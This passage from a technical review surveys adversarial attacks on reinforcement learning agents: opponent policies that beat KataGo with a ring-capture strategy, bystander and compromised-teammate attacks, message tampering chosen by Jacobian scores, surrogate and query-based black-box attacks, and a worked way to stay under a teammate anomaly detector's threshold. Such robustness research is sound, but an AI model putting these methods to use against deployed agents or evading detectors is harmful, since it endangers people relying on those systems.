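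Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in "You Shall Not Pass" and in sumo wrestling, so an unfamiliar sight alone doesn't explain the result. But they won up to 30–50% of games in a penalty shootout, so an adversary in that game needs less skill than its win rate suggests.

In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did. It did even worse when the wrestlers were four-legged "ants". Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of joint positions the adversary can use to confuse the victim (15 for an ant, 24 for a humanoid). But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation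 is right.

They also retrained the runner against its adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first, but it used a different method, tripping the runner up. Retraining seems to have protected the runner from confusion but not from physical interference.

### The attack on KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their sports, so their weaknesses might have come from poor training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search then explores how the game might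 continue. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

The adversary had its own network and search. In normal self-play, a program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which would be a mistake here because the two players choose moves differently. Wang and colleagues instead used KataGo's network whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn. They also started training against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved, since it would learn little from losing every game.

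Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules, the game then ended with the adversary ahead. This looks like a technicality, and once a hard-coded rule about passing was added, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. It lost 97.3% of games with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. It still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move.

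The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Since the adversary is not a stronger player overall, its wins reveal a particular weakness in KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the adversary needs the victim's network. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player whom amateurs can beat should not win any games against them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better by studying the adversary's games and copying its strategy by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

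### Three attempts to defend a Go program

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defence over a longer period and added two more. The second was a nine-round arms race in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new victim. The third tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might misjudge a group that stretches a long way. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant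 parts of the board directly.

All three defended programs lost to newly trained adversaries:

| Victim | Visits per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Victim after nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
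| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows come from different adversaries, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The 91% comes from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then forbids it from recapturing. The other five come from variants of the ring attack. People barely notice the differences between these variants, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against another.

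The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, although the adversary from the final round of the arms race held up much better under deeper search. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computing. In the arms race, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerabilities, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never have its weaknesses exposed.

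### Is this the least effective kind of attack?

In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues consider adversarial opponents the most feasible of their five attack vectors, but also the most difficult and least effective. An adversary only needs to be able to act in the environment, but it must find situations that the victim has neither met nor learned to handle. They add that better generalisation could counter the attack. Their table of such attacks doesn't include the one on KataGo, which had appeared two months before the survey.

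The description "most feasible" fits the attack itself, since the Go adversary only places stones or passes. Preparing the attack is harder. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries needed millions of steps of practice against the victim, and Wang and colleagues' needed a copy of the victim's network to query. An adversary that couldn't practise in private would have to train in public games and lose a great many of them before it learned to win.

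"Most difficult" is also fairly accurate. The ring attack took 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, whereas FGSM needs a millisecond or two to alter an image. But people may be able to learn such an attack once it has been found.

The evidence contradicts "least effective" as a general claim. A 97% win rate against a superhuman player leaves little room for a more effective attack, and KataGo's skill didn't generalise well enough to stop this one. The attack can also be weak, as the ant wrestlers show. Attack vectors are hard to compare because their effectiveness depends on the limits set on the attacker. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

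### Bystanders, and rewards written by a language model

An adversary may not be able to join the victim's game as an opponent. For this case, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents, which belong to neither side, in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the adversary doesn't know the victim's reward, so it can't train its agents on the opposite reward. Instead, it rewards them for progress along "failure paths", such as damage to the victim and delay to its task, with each path weighted by importance.

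The bystanders see only part of what happens, and learn at the end of an episode whether the victim failed. Peng and colleagues therefore trained a network $M$ with a memory to estimate a reward from the bystanders' observation $o_t$ at each step, so that the estimates add up to the final result $R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(R - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

In a StarCraft II battle between two sides of eight soldiers, neutral soldiers cut the victims' win rate from 95% to 8%. On a simulated motorway with three victim cars, three adversarial cars and two others, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At a junction, it fell from 72% to 28%.

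These agents are neutral only in that they have no stake in the task. A car on the same motorway can still block a lane or cause a crash, so these agents fit the definition of an adversarial opponent. We also can't tell from the win rates whether the bystanders confuse the victims or just get in their way. Blinding the victims, as Gleave and colleagues did, would help to separate the two effects. The distinction matters on the road because driving isn't zero-sum and even an optimal driver may be unable to avoid someone determined to crash into them.

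Retraining again had a drawback. In one StarCraft task, it raised the victims' win rate against the same bystanders from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model to design rewards for training an opponent. The attack itself consists only of the opponent's moves. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, an opponent trains briefly with each, and GPT-4o picks the best from the training records. For sumo, the final reward includes points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the victim, with more weight on aggression as the opponent's win rate improves.

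The second part of the method looks for critical states, where a bad action by the victim costs it the most. The adversary finds them by replacing the victim's actions with random ones and checking how much the victim's return drops. It then trains further with the reward

$$R_{\text{total}} = R + \lambda\,(\Delta A - \Delta O)\,c$$

where $R$ is the reward that GPT-4o wrote, $c$ is 1 in critical states and 0 elsewhere, $\Delta A$ measures the change in the victim's next action, $\Delta O$ measures the change in what it observes, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. The adversary thus earns most from small changes to the scene that cause large changes in behaviour.

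| Game | Win-or-lose reward only | Reward from GPT-4o | With critical states as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 80% | 85% |
| Humanoid sumo | 37% | 60% | 65% |
| Motorway exit | 28% | 51% | 55% |

The first column shows Jiang et al.'s reproduction of the method of Gleave et al., who had reported 86% in "You Shall Not Pass" from the best of five training runs. The full new method only matches that figure, so its advantage may depend on the choice of victim and the amount of training. Jiang et al. call the attack black-box, but their adversary sees everything the victim observes, and the search for critical states requires a simulator in which it can override the victim's actions.

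### A compromised teammate

In a cooperative team, the adversary may take over a member by falsifying what that member sees, changing its actions, or replacing its policy. In all three cases, the other members see a teammate behaving strangely.

Peng and colleagues describe one such attack, Adversarial Minority Influence, in which a single compromised agent tries to steer the rest of its team towards bad decisions. They point out that the team might fail merely because it has lost a useful member. In their experiments, making one member act at random severely raised the failure rate. A fair test should therefore attribute to influence only the damage beyond what a random or idle teammate causes. Gleave and colleagues made a similar comparison when they compared their adversary with random and limp opponents.

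Teammates who know each other's habits can notice a takeover. In the method that Dán (2025), in *From Pixels to Policies*, presents, each agent $i$ learns to predict the actions of each teammate $j$ from its own observations. When it sees the teammate take action $a_j$, it computes a score

$$z = \ln \frac{p_{ij}(a_j)}{\max_a p_{ij}(a)}$$

and raises the alarm if the average over recent steps falls below a threshold. The score is 0 for the action it considered most likely and negative for any other.

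Suppose a car in a convoy expects the car ahead to brake with probability 0.6, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerate with probability 0.1. The scores for these actions are 0, −0.69 and −1.79, so a normal car averages about −0.39. A compromised car that always accelerates averages −1.79, and a threshold of −1 would soon detect it.

An adversary who knows the predictions and the threshold can adapt. In this example, it could accelerate on 55% of the steps and brake on the others to keep the expected average just above −1. Dán treats this as a constrained problem, in which the adversary does as much harm as possible while keeping its expected score acceptable to every teammate.

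Detecting an attack helps only if the team can respond to it. Dán reports that, under attack, an undefended team won 0% of the time, a team that detects and responds won 36%, and a team made robust in training by a rival method won 35%. An "oracle", presumably a team that knows who is under attack, won 75%. If so, slow or mistaken detection causes many of the detecting team's remaining losses.

### Altered messages and false ones

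Teammates may also depend on messages from one another. Suppose a car reports to the cars behind it that a cyclist is entering a junction. If an attacker changes this message to "junction clear" in transit, the attack is a communication perturbation. If the attacker instead sends "junction clear" from a car they control, it is malicious communication.

Sending false messages is easier than altering real ones, as Standen and colleagues point out in the survey, but false messages may also be easier to defend against because they don't come from a trusted source. An altered message still appears to come from its original sender. Agents often invent codes in training that people can't read, so the adversary may not need to keep its changes small.

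The survey covers two studies of altered messages. Tu and colleagues attacked networks that work together to identify an object from several angles, both with access to those networks and by transferring attacks developed on other networks. Xue and colleagues attacked three methods that reinforcement learning agents use to communicate. Without access to the victims' networks, Xue and colleagues trained an adversary to lower the team's reward.

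Blumenkamp and Prorok studied false messages by training a team, freezing its policy, and then adding a selfish agent that could send it messages. The selfish agent learned messages that raised its own reward and harmed the team as a side effect. Each agent in this system combines the messages it receives and passes the result to its neighbours, so a false message affects nearby agents most. Standen and colleagues expect a broadcast to do more harm because it reaches every agent at once, but neither of the two studies of false messages in their survey tested this.

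### Finding the weakest link

In earlier attacks on messages, the adversary mostly chose targets without considering which would do the most damage. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen and colleagues assume an adversary that knows the agents' networks and can alter some of the messages to one agent at a time. They distinguish whether an attack succeeds in changing that agent's action from how much it affects the team.

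The adversary first needs a measure of what it wants, called a loss function, which it tries to make as large as possible. Let $p(a) = e^{Q(a)} / \sum_b e^{Q(b)}$ turn the agent's Q-values into probabilities, and let $D(a) = \max_b Q(b) - Q(a)$ be the value lost by taking action $a$ instead of the best one. The three loss functions are

$$L_u = -\ln p(a_{\text{best}}), \qquad L_m = \ln p(a_{\text{worst}}), \qquad L_w = \frac{\sum_a D(a) \ln p(a)}{\sum_a D(a)}$$

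The usual untargeted loss $L_u$ favours any change of action. The maximum loss $L_m$ targets the worst action, which may be hard to induce. (The formula for $L_m$ here follows the paper's description; the printed formula has the largest $D(a)$ in place of the worst action's Q-value.) The weighted loss $L_w$ is a compromise that favours each action in proportion to the harm it does.

Suppose an agent's four actions have Q-values of 5, 4.9, 2 and 1. An attack with the untargeted loss may switch the agent to the second action, which hurts the team little because its Q-value is only 0.1 lower. An attack with the maximum loss targets the fourth action. The weighted loss gives the second action a weight of about 0.01, the third 0.42 and the fourth 0.56, so the adversary can push the agent to the third action if that is easier than the fourth.

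To choose its targets, the adversary computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each message, which is part of a table of derivatives called the Jacobian. The score of the message from agent $j$ to agent $i$ adds up the absolute values over the message's entries $m_{ij,k}$:

$$P(i, j) = \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{ij,k}} \right|$$

1. For each agent, the adversary ranks the incoming messages by score and keeps the top $k$.
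2. It selects the agent whose top messages have the largest total score.
3. It attacks only if this total exceeds a threshold $\phi$.
4. It then alters the chosen messages by projected gradient descent.

The score estimates how far the loss would rise if every entry moved by one unit in the harmful direction. It is the same sum that made tiny changes to many pixels so powerful. The experiments limit the Euclidean length of the change, so the measure that exactly matches them would be the Euclidean length of the gradient.

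Standen and colleagues tested the attack in five environments, which were a navigation task, two versions of a hunting game and two traffic games with one or four junctions. The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL, a method in which they learn a code of a few fixed messages. The researchers attacked about a quarter, half or three quarters of the steps, for a total of thirty scenarios. They compared the attack with others that used six older rules based on the agents' Q-values to select when and whom to attack, picked messages at random and used the untargeted loss.

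The larger traffic game, with up to 20 cars that share observations, shows why success and impact need separate measures. These are the results with attacks on about half of the steps:

| Attack | Attacked steps on which the action changed | Team reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −28.2 | 0.14 |
| Rival rule: ratio of highest to lowest Q-value | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 |
| Rival rule: difference between highest and lowest Q-value | 96% | −188.7 | 15.2 |
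| Jacobian score with weighted loss | 99% | −210.6 | 17.3 |
| Jacobian score with maximum loss | 99% | −218.4 | 18.0 |

The ratio rule changed the car's action every time and did almost no harm.

The Jacobian score with the untargeted loss did equally little, with a reward of about −31. A short calculation suggests why. The cars can only stop or go, so let $g$ be the difference between the two Q-values and $q$ the probability $p$ of the action that the car doesn't prefer. Then

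$$|\nabla L_u| = q\,|\nabla g|, \qquad |\nabla L_w| = (1-q)\,|\nabla g|$$

Both losses initially push a message in the same direction, but they rank moments differently. The weighted score is 99 times the untargeted one when the car is confident, with $q = 0.01$, but the two are equal when the car is undecided. The untargeted score therefore leads the adversary to attack at moments when the car has almost no preference between actions and a wrong action does little harm.

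The choice of message mattered less. Standen and colleagues report that their ranking roughly matched or beat random choice in 29 of the 30 scenarios, but many were close to ties. In the larger traffic game with half the steps attacked, random choice with the weighted loss did slightly more damage than the ranking (−219.6 against −210.6). The ranking helped most clearly in the hunting game with diagonal moves, where it lowered the reward at the highest attack rate from 20.8 to 17.1.

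The new attack was the best in half of all the scenarios, and Standen and colleagues report in their extended abstract that it beat the rival attacks there by a mean of 42%. That average covers only the scenarios it won, so an adversary who had to choose a method in advance should expect a smaller improvement. The wins were also concentrated in the scenarios with shared observations, where one of the two new versions gave the lowest average reward in eleven of fifteen.

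Teams that used RIAL were much harder to harm. Each RIAL message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the experiments allowed changes of size 1. Standen and colleagues suggest a simple defence for such codes, which is to replace any invalid message with the nearest valid one. Neighbouring messages are 2 apart, so this would undo every change smaller than 1 and force the adversary to replace whole messages.

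Some teams did better under attack than without it. In the navigation task, the RIAL team's reward rose from 0.68 to 1.38 under one of the rival attacks, and the average number of agents that reached the goal rose from 1.85 to 2.43 out of three. With shared observations, attacks on a quarter of the steps raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2 in most cases. Standen and colleagues had assumed that the agents were well trained and had accurate Q-values, and they conclude that this assumption was wrong. If the agents had learned a mediocre way of working together, an altered message could push them out of it. Poor Q-values also mislead the adversary, because it uses the victim's estimates to decide which action is worst.

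## What the adversary needs to know

Suppose three people want to crash the same self-driving car. An engineer has a copy of the car's network but can't get near the car. A mechanic can feed test images into the car's computer and read the resulting steering commands. A neighbour can only film the car from a window. The engineer is usually called a white-box adversary and the other two black-box adversaries, although the mechanic can run thousands of experiments and the neighbour can't run any.

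Papers also disagree about what each label includes. Schott and colleagues count the training data as part of white-box knowledge, whereas Xiao and colleagues list only the network's architecture, its parameters and the ability to query it. The black-box adversary in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) knows nothing about the victim's network but can practise in the victim's environment. The adversary in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) prepares only from recordings of safe runs of the task, which may come from a controller other than the victim.

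### Eight things an adversary may know

| Knowledge | What the adversary can do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Build a substitute network of the same shape |
| Parameters | Compute exact gradients, given the architecture |
| Q-values or action probabilities | See how close the victim is to choosing another action |
| Chosen actions only | Train a substitute to imitate the victim |
| The right to query | Submit inputs of its own choosing and see the response |
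| The training environment | Train a substitute from scratch, or practise the attack |
| The true state | Judge which actions would do harm at this moment |
| The victim's action before it takes effect | Replace the action, or prepare a response to it |

An adversary who has the first two items also gets others. The engineer can run the copied network on any input, so she can read its Q-values and query it as often as she likes. But she can't learn from the copy how the car behaves on a wet road or where the nearest cyclist is. The neighbour can see the cyclist but knows nothing about the network, so a single scale from black-box to white-box can't represent the difference between them.

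Some knowledge, for example access to the training environment, matters only when preparing the attack, while the true state matters during the attack itself. An adversary that alters actions can see the victim's choice first, but one that alters observations has to act before the victim chooses. Schott and colleagues let the adversary in their general model see the state, the observation and the action, but they note that one could easily restrict it to partial information.

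Standen and colleagues classify both of the action attacks by Tessler and colleagues as using no information about the victim, the same category as image rotations. This fits the random disturbances in Tessler and colleagues' experiments, but the worst-case adversary in their definitions needs some knowledge of the victim's policy.

### Borrowing a gradient from another network

To run a gradient attack such as FGSM, an adversary needs the architecture and parameters of the victim's network and the current observation. An adversary without access to that network can compute the gradient on a substitute network (a surrogate) for the same task or a related one, then use the resulting perturbation on the victim.

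The surrogate doesn't have to be an accurate copy. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it is enough if the two networks agree on most signs. Take the earlier example of 7,056 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, where a white-box adversary shifts the output by $70.56\,\epsilon$. If a surrogate gives the right sign for 60% of the pixels, the other 40% work against the attack, and the shift is

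$$(0.6 - 0.4) \times 70.56\,\epsilon \approx 14.1\,\epsilon$$

The adversary now needs an $\epsilon$ of about 0.021 instead of 0.00425 to make the car accelerate. That is five times as much, but the attack is still about 17 times as effective as typical random noise.

In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested whether perturbations transfer between DQNs that play Pong. Their adversary knows the victim's input format and reward function but not its architecture. They computed perturbations for 100 random observations from the victim's stored experience, using two methods, FGSM and one that alters a few influential pixels. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected a second network.

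That second network had a similar architecture and learned from the same stored experience, which an outsider wouldn't normally have. The full attack also took place during training. A replica of the victim learned alongside it from the same observations, and the adversary used the replica to compute perturbations that made the victim learn to lose. The experiment therefore supports the use of surrogates but doesn't test an execution-time attack with an independently trained surrogate. Huang and colleagues tested such attacks and found that they worked but did less damage than attacks with direct access.

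*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of using a DQN as a substitute for an unknown agent trained with PPO. The adversary still needs an environment to train the substitute in, and a company that trains warehouse robots in a private simulator has no reason to share it.

### Learning a surrogate by eavesdropping

*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) drops the assumption that the adversary has access to the environment. The adversary intercepts and alters the frames on their way to the victim, and may also eavesdrop on the victim's actions or rewards. The motivating example is a vehicle that sends camera images to a server over a wireless network and receives commands through a separate channel, which may be encrypted.

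They attacked DQN and PPO agents on four Atari games, with a different substitute for each combination of signals:

| What the adversary observes | What the substitute learns to do | Strength of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frames only | Predict the next frame | Usually weaker than with a surrogate trained in the environment, but about equal in Breakout |
| Frames and rewards | Estimate the return to expect | Generally needs a larger perturbation |
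| Frames and actions | Imitate the victim | Comparable to a surrogate trained in the environment, in all four games |

The first row is the most surprising, because the adversary doesn't know the victim's goal or available actions. Inkawhich and colleagues explain that a network that predicts the next frame has to track whatever moves, including the paddle or submarine that the victim controls. Breakout suits this approach because the next frame depends only on the current one and the victim's action. In the other games, objects outside the victim's control also move, so the prediction is a less reliable guide to the victim's policy.

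Inkawhich and colleagues attacked only agents that had trained with noise, because small random noise also badly reduced the performance of ordinary agents in these tests. A successful attack on an ordinary agent would therefore not have shown that the substitute helped. They also found that an iterative attack did no better than a single gradient step, perhaps because the extra steps fitted the perturbation too closely to the substitute.

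Eavesdropping can take a long time. The researchers repeatedly filled a memory with 100,000 frames and trained on it, for 2.5 million training iterations in total. If an iteration is one batch of 64 frames, the adversary watched about 5.3 million frames. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have to drive continuously for about six days to produce that many.

The adversary in the 2026 paper on robot controllers learns a surrogate policy and a model of the safety constraints from recordings of safe runs, so it doesn't need to watch the victim in advance. During the attack, it reads each observation, uses its own models to search for a perturbation, and adds the perturbation to what the victim receives. It needs access to the sensor data at every step, but not to the victim's outputs.

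### Estimating a gradient with queries

The mechanic doesn't need a surrogate. To find out how one pixel affects the network, he can submit the same image twice, once with the pixel slightly brighter and once slightly darker. This is the method of finite differences:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + \delta e_i) - L(x - \delta e_i)}{2\delta}$$

Here $L$ is the loss the adversary wants to increase, $\delta$ is the size of the test change, and $e_i$ is 1 at input $i$ and 0 elsewhere. With $n$ inputs, the full gradient takes $2n$ queries, which is 14,112 for one 84 by 84 pixel grey image and 56,448 for the four images an Atari agent receives.

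The answers to the adversary's queries must be numerical, such as Q-values or action probabilities, because a gradient estimated from the chosen action alone is almost always zero. The adversary also can't realistically query a car while it is driving. At ten decisions a second, 14,112 queries would take over 23 minutes, and the car would act on every test image. Query access therefore usually means access to a copy of the victim, or to a victim that isn't in use.

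Xiao and colleagues reduced the number of queries by assuming that influential pixels lie close together:

1. The adversary estimates the gradient at some randomly chosen pixels.
2. It keeps those where the gradient is at least a threshold $\theta$ in size.
3. It estimates the gradient at their neighbours and again keeps the influential ones.
4. It repeats this for a set number of rounds.

Under certain assumptions about how gradients vary between neighbours, this method provably finds influential pixels more efficiently than random sampling. Suppose 10% of all pixels are influential. The method has an advantage if a neighbour of a moderately influential pixel has more than a 10% chance of being influential. It would have no advantage in the example above, where every pixel matters equally.

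If the search finds all $S$ influential pixels, the error in the estimated gradient $\hat\nabla L$ satisfies

$$\lVert \hat\nabla L - \nabla L \rVert_1 \le S C \delta^2 + (n - S)\,\theta$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on how smoothly the loss changes. The first term comes from using test changes of finite size, and the second from the pixels that the adversary skipped. A higher threshold saves queries but allows a larger error.

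### The requirements and results of Xiao and colleagues

Xiao and colleagues list three requirements for each of their twelve attacks. The table below shows the main types, and its last column adds a requirement that follows from how each attack works.

| Attack | Architecture | Parameters | Queries | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on observations | Yes | Yes | Yes | The current observation |
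| FGSM on a surrogate trained from scratch | No | No | No | The original training environment |
| FGSM on an imitator | No | No | Yes | The victim's Q-values |
| Finite differences | No | No | Yes | Numerical outputs |
| Perturbation of Q-values to change the action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Access to the software that selects the action |
| Search for harmful dynamics | No | No | Yes | An environment with adjustable physics |

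Xiao and colleagues say in the text that training a surrogate from scratch requires the original training environment, although the three "No" entries make this look like the least demanding attack. That environment may be harder to obtain than queries. Someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner can test how it responds to all kinds of rooms, but doesn't get the manufacturer's simulator. In one version of the experiment, the surrogate also had the same architecture as the victim, which an adversary could arrange only by knowing or guessing the architecture.

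The imitation attack also requires each query to return the victim's Q-values for all actions, because the surrogate learns from them. If braking has a value of 4.1 and accelerating 4.0, the surrogate can learn that the victim is almost undecided, which it couldn't tell from the choice to brake alone. The imitator models used by Inkawhich and colleagues had to learn from chosen actions alone.

In the TORCS driving simulator, Xiao and colleagues tested attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.05 or 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the black-box attacks harmed the victim. Attacks based on imitation or finite differences did more damage than those using surrogates trained from scratch, whether or not the surrogate had the victim's architecture. At least in this test, querying the victim helped the attacker more than having its training environment.

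The search for influential pixels did about as much damage as the full finite-difference method, with far fewer queries:

| Rounds of search | Queries per image, limit 0.05 | Queries per image, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,233 | 1,234 |
| 20 | 2,042 | 2,028 |
| 40 | 3,513 | 3,555 |
| 100 | 5,926 | 6,093 |
| Full method | 14,112 | 14,112 |

Even 1,233 queries per image are too many for a real-time attack, so Xiao and colleagues also estimated one average gradient from early frames and reused the perturbation on all later ones. To save more queries, they used only the fifth of the early frames whose Q-values varied most between actions. Choosing from the first ten frames was enough in Pong but not in TORCS, where 60 frames worked reasonably well. The twelve frames selected in TORCS need about 6,000 queries each, or roughly 71,000 in total, but the adversary can make these queries before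 the harmful part of the attack begins.

### Opponents that read the victim's network

Adversaries can also learn by trial and error, without estimating any gradient of the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues trained their opponents this way. Schott and colleagues class such attacks as black-box, although the Go adversary also queried the victim's network.

Gleave and colleagues also recorded a victim network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, over 20,000 steps against each opponent. Adversarial opponents produced activations unlike those in normal play. An adversary that could read these values might therefore learn more quickly which of its moves disturb the victim.

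Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this in a simulated football game where each player controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims for 50 million time steps each, then trained four kinds of adversary against them for just as long. One saw only the game. Another also saw the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of the state's value. A third saw the activations of the victim's final hidden layer, and a fourth saw all of these.

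The adversary can use the probabilities to anticipate the victim's next move. The value estimate helps because the game is nearly zero-sum, so the adversary's value is roughly the negative of the victim's. All three informed adversaries learned faster than the uninformed one and finished with better results. The two that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as the uninformed adversary after 50 million.

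The advantage of inside information was smaller in other tests. Casper and colleagues trained adversaries to alter the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, so that it would produce toxic text. The adversaries that could read its activations were ahead after 90,000 steps, but those that couldn't had caught up by 150,000. In a simulated robot task, training a victim against an adversary with inside information made it no more robust than training it against one without.

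The football adversary also has to receive this information during play. It could get the information from a stolen copy of the network only if it knew what the victim was observing, which it does in the football game because both players see the same picture. On a road, a hostile driver would have to reconstruct the view from the victim's cameras quickly enough to act on it.

### Attacks on teams without a surrogate

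*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, tests how little an adversary needs to know to disrupt a team. Training an imitator requires pairs of observations and actions, so the researchers considered two adversaries with less information. One can read and alter the agents' observations. The other can only alter them, as someone might send a false GPS signal without knowing the true one. Both know the number of agents and the size and range of their observations.

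The first adversary exploits the fact that teammates usually need to agree about their surroundings. If two soldiers in StarCraft both see that the same enemy is the weakest, they can attack it together. The adversary trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations $o_{-i}$ of its teammates. It then looks for small perturbations that make the prediction as wrong as possible:

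$$\max_{\delta} \ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The Misalign attack uses ten steps of projected gradient descent on the adversary's own network. The adversary doesn't need to know what the agents do or what their goals are.

The second adversary can't compute anything from the observations, so it pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions. If two agents must catch a target at a point on a plane, the adversary could add $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$ to the coordinates that one agent sees and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon)$ to the other's. For larger teams, it takes the directions from the rows of a Hadamard matrix, which are perpendicular and contain only 1 and −1.

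Both attacks were tested on 22 tasks, which involved collecting food, moving shelves in a warehouse or fighting in StarCraft. The Misalign adversary normally watched 5,000 time steps before it attacked. As few as 1,000 could be enough, and watching for longer, up to 100,000 steps, brought no consistent improvement. Misalign was compared with a white-box attack, an imitator that also learned from 5,000 steps, and the most harmful of several kinds of random noise.

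In six of the ten food tasks, at least one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitator. Misalign also beat the imitator at many perturbation sizes in five of the six StarCraft tasks, and in two of those it came close to the white-box attack. The imitator might improve with more data, since Inkawhich and colleagues trained theirs on millions of frames. The comparison therefore applies to an adversary that has watched only briefly, and observed actions may still be useful to one with more time.

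The Hadamard attack beat random noise in many tasks but struggled to in three StarCraft tasks. It isn't clear that the perpendicular directions explain its successes. In 100 dimensions, random patterns of $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.1, but the attack consistently beat noise even in the warehouse, where each observation contains between 71 and 351 numbers.

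Reading the observations also helps an adversary that can attack only part of the team. The prediction network identifies the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', which suggests that they see what most of the team agrees on. Compared with choosing targets at random, choosing them this way made the Hadamard attack reduce the return by a further 11.5% of its normal value on average in the food tasks, and by about 6% in the warehouse and in StarCraft.

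### Are white-box tests unrealistic?

Andam and colleagues say it is impractical for an attacker to have complete knowledge of a deployed policy. Many people who might want to attack a car will never see the parameters of its policy, so a test in which the attacker has those parameters doesn't measure how likely they are to succeed.

Schott and colleagues accept that white-box attacks are idealised but value them for testing agents under extreme conditions. An adversary can ignore knowledge it doesn't need, so the best white-box attack is at least as harmful as the best black-box attack under the same limits on perturbations. An agent that withstands the best white-box attack will therefore withstand any black-box attack within those limits.

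This argument applies only to the best white-box attack, which researchers rarely know. *SEBA* (2025), a black-box method for agents that see images, reports stronger attacks than existing white-box methods on Atari games and simulated robots. Having less information can't have made its attacks stronger, so the white-box methods must have used their information poorly. Xiao and colleagues likewise found in TORCS that FGSM with full access did less harm than a white-box attack that trained a network to produce the perturbations. Resistance to FGSM is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the worst-case attack.

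The imitators that Inkawhich and colleagues used and the Misalign attack suggest that keeping an agent's network secret is weak protection against anyone who can read and alter its observations. But the transfer tests by Huang and colleagues and the Go adversary's low win rates against other programs showed that secrecy does make attacks harder.

Casper and colleagues believe that developers can usually keep white-box access from attackers, which gives defenders an advantage because they can use the network to find flaws first. They also argue that outside auditors may need white-box access, since they may miss some flaws if they can only query the agent. The football results support this for audits with limited time, because ten times as much practice takes much longer. The GPT-2 results suggest that a patient attacker without white-box access can sometimes do as well as one who has it.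 Xiao and colleagues expect attacks with query access to become more realistic as more consumer products use reinforcement learning, because anyone who buys such a product may be able to query it.

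## What the adversary wants

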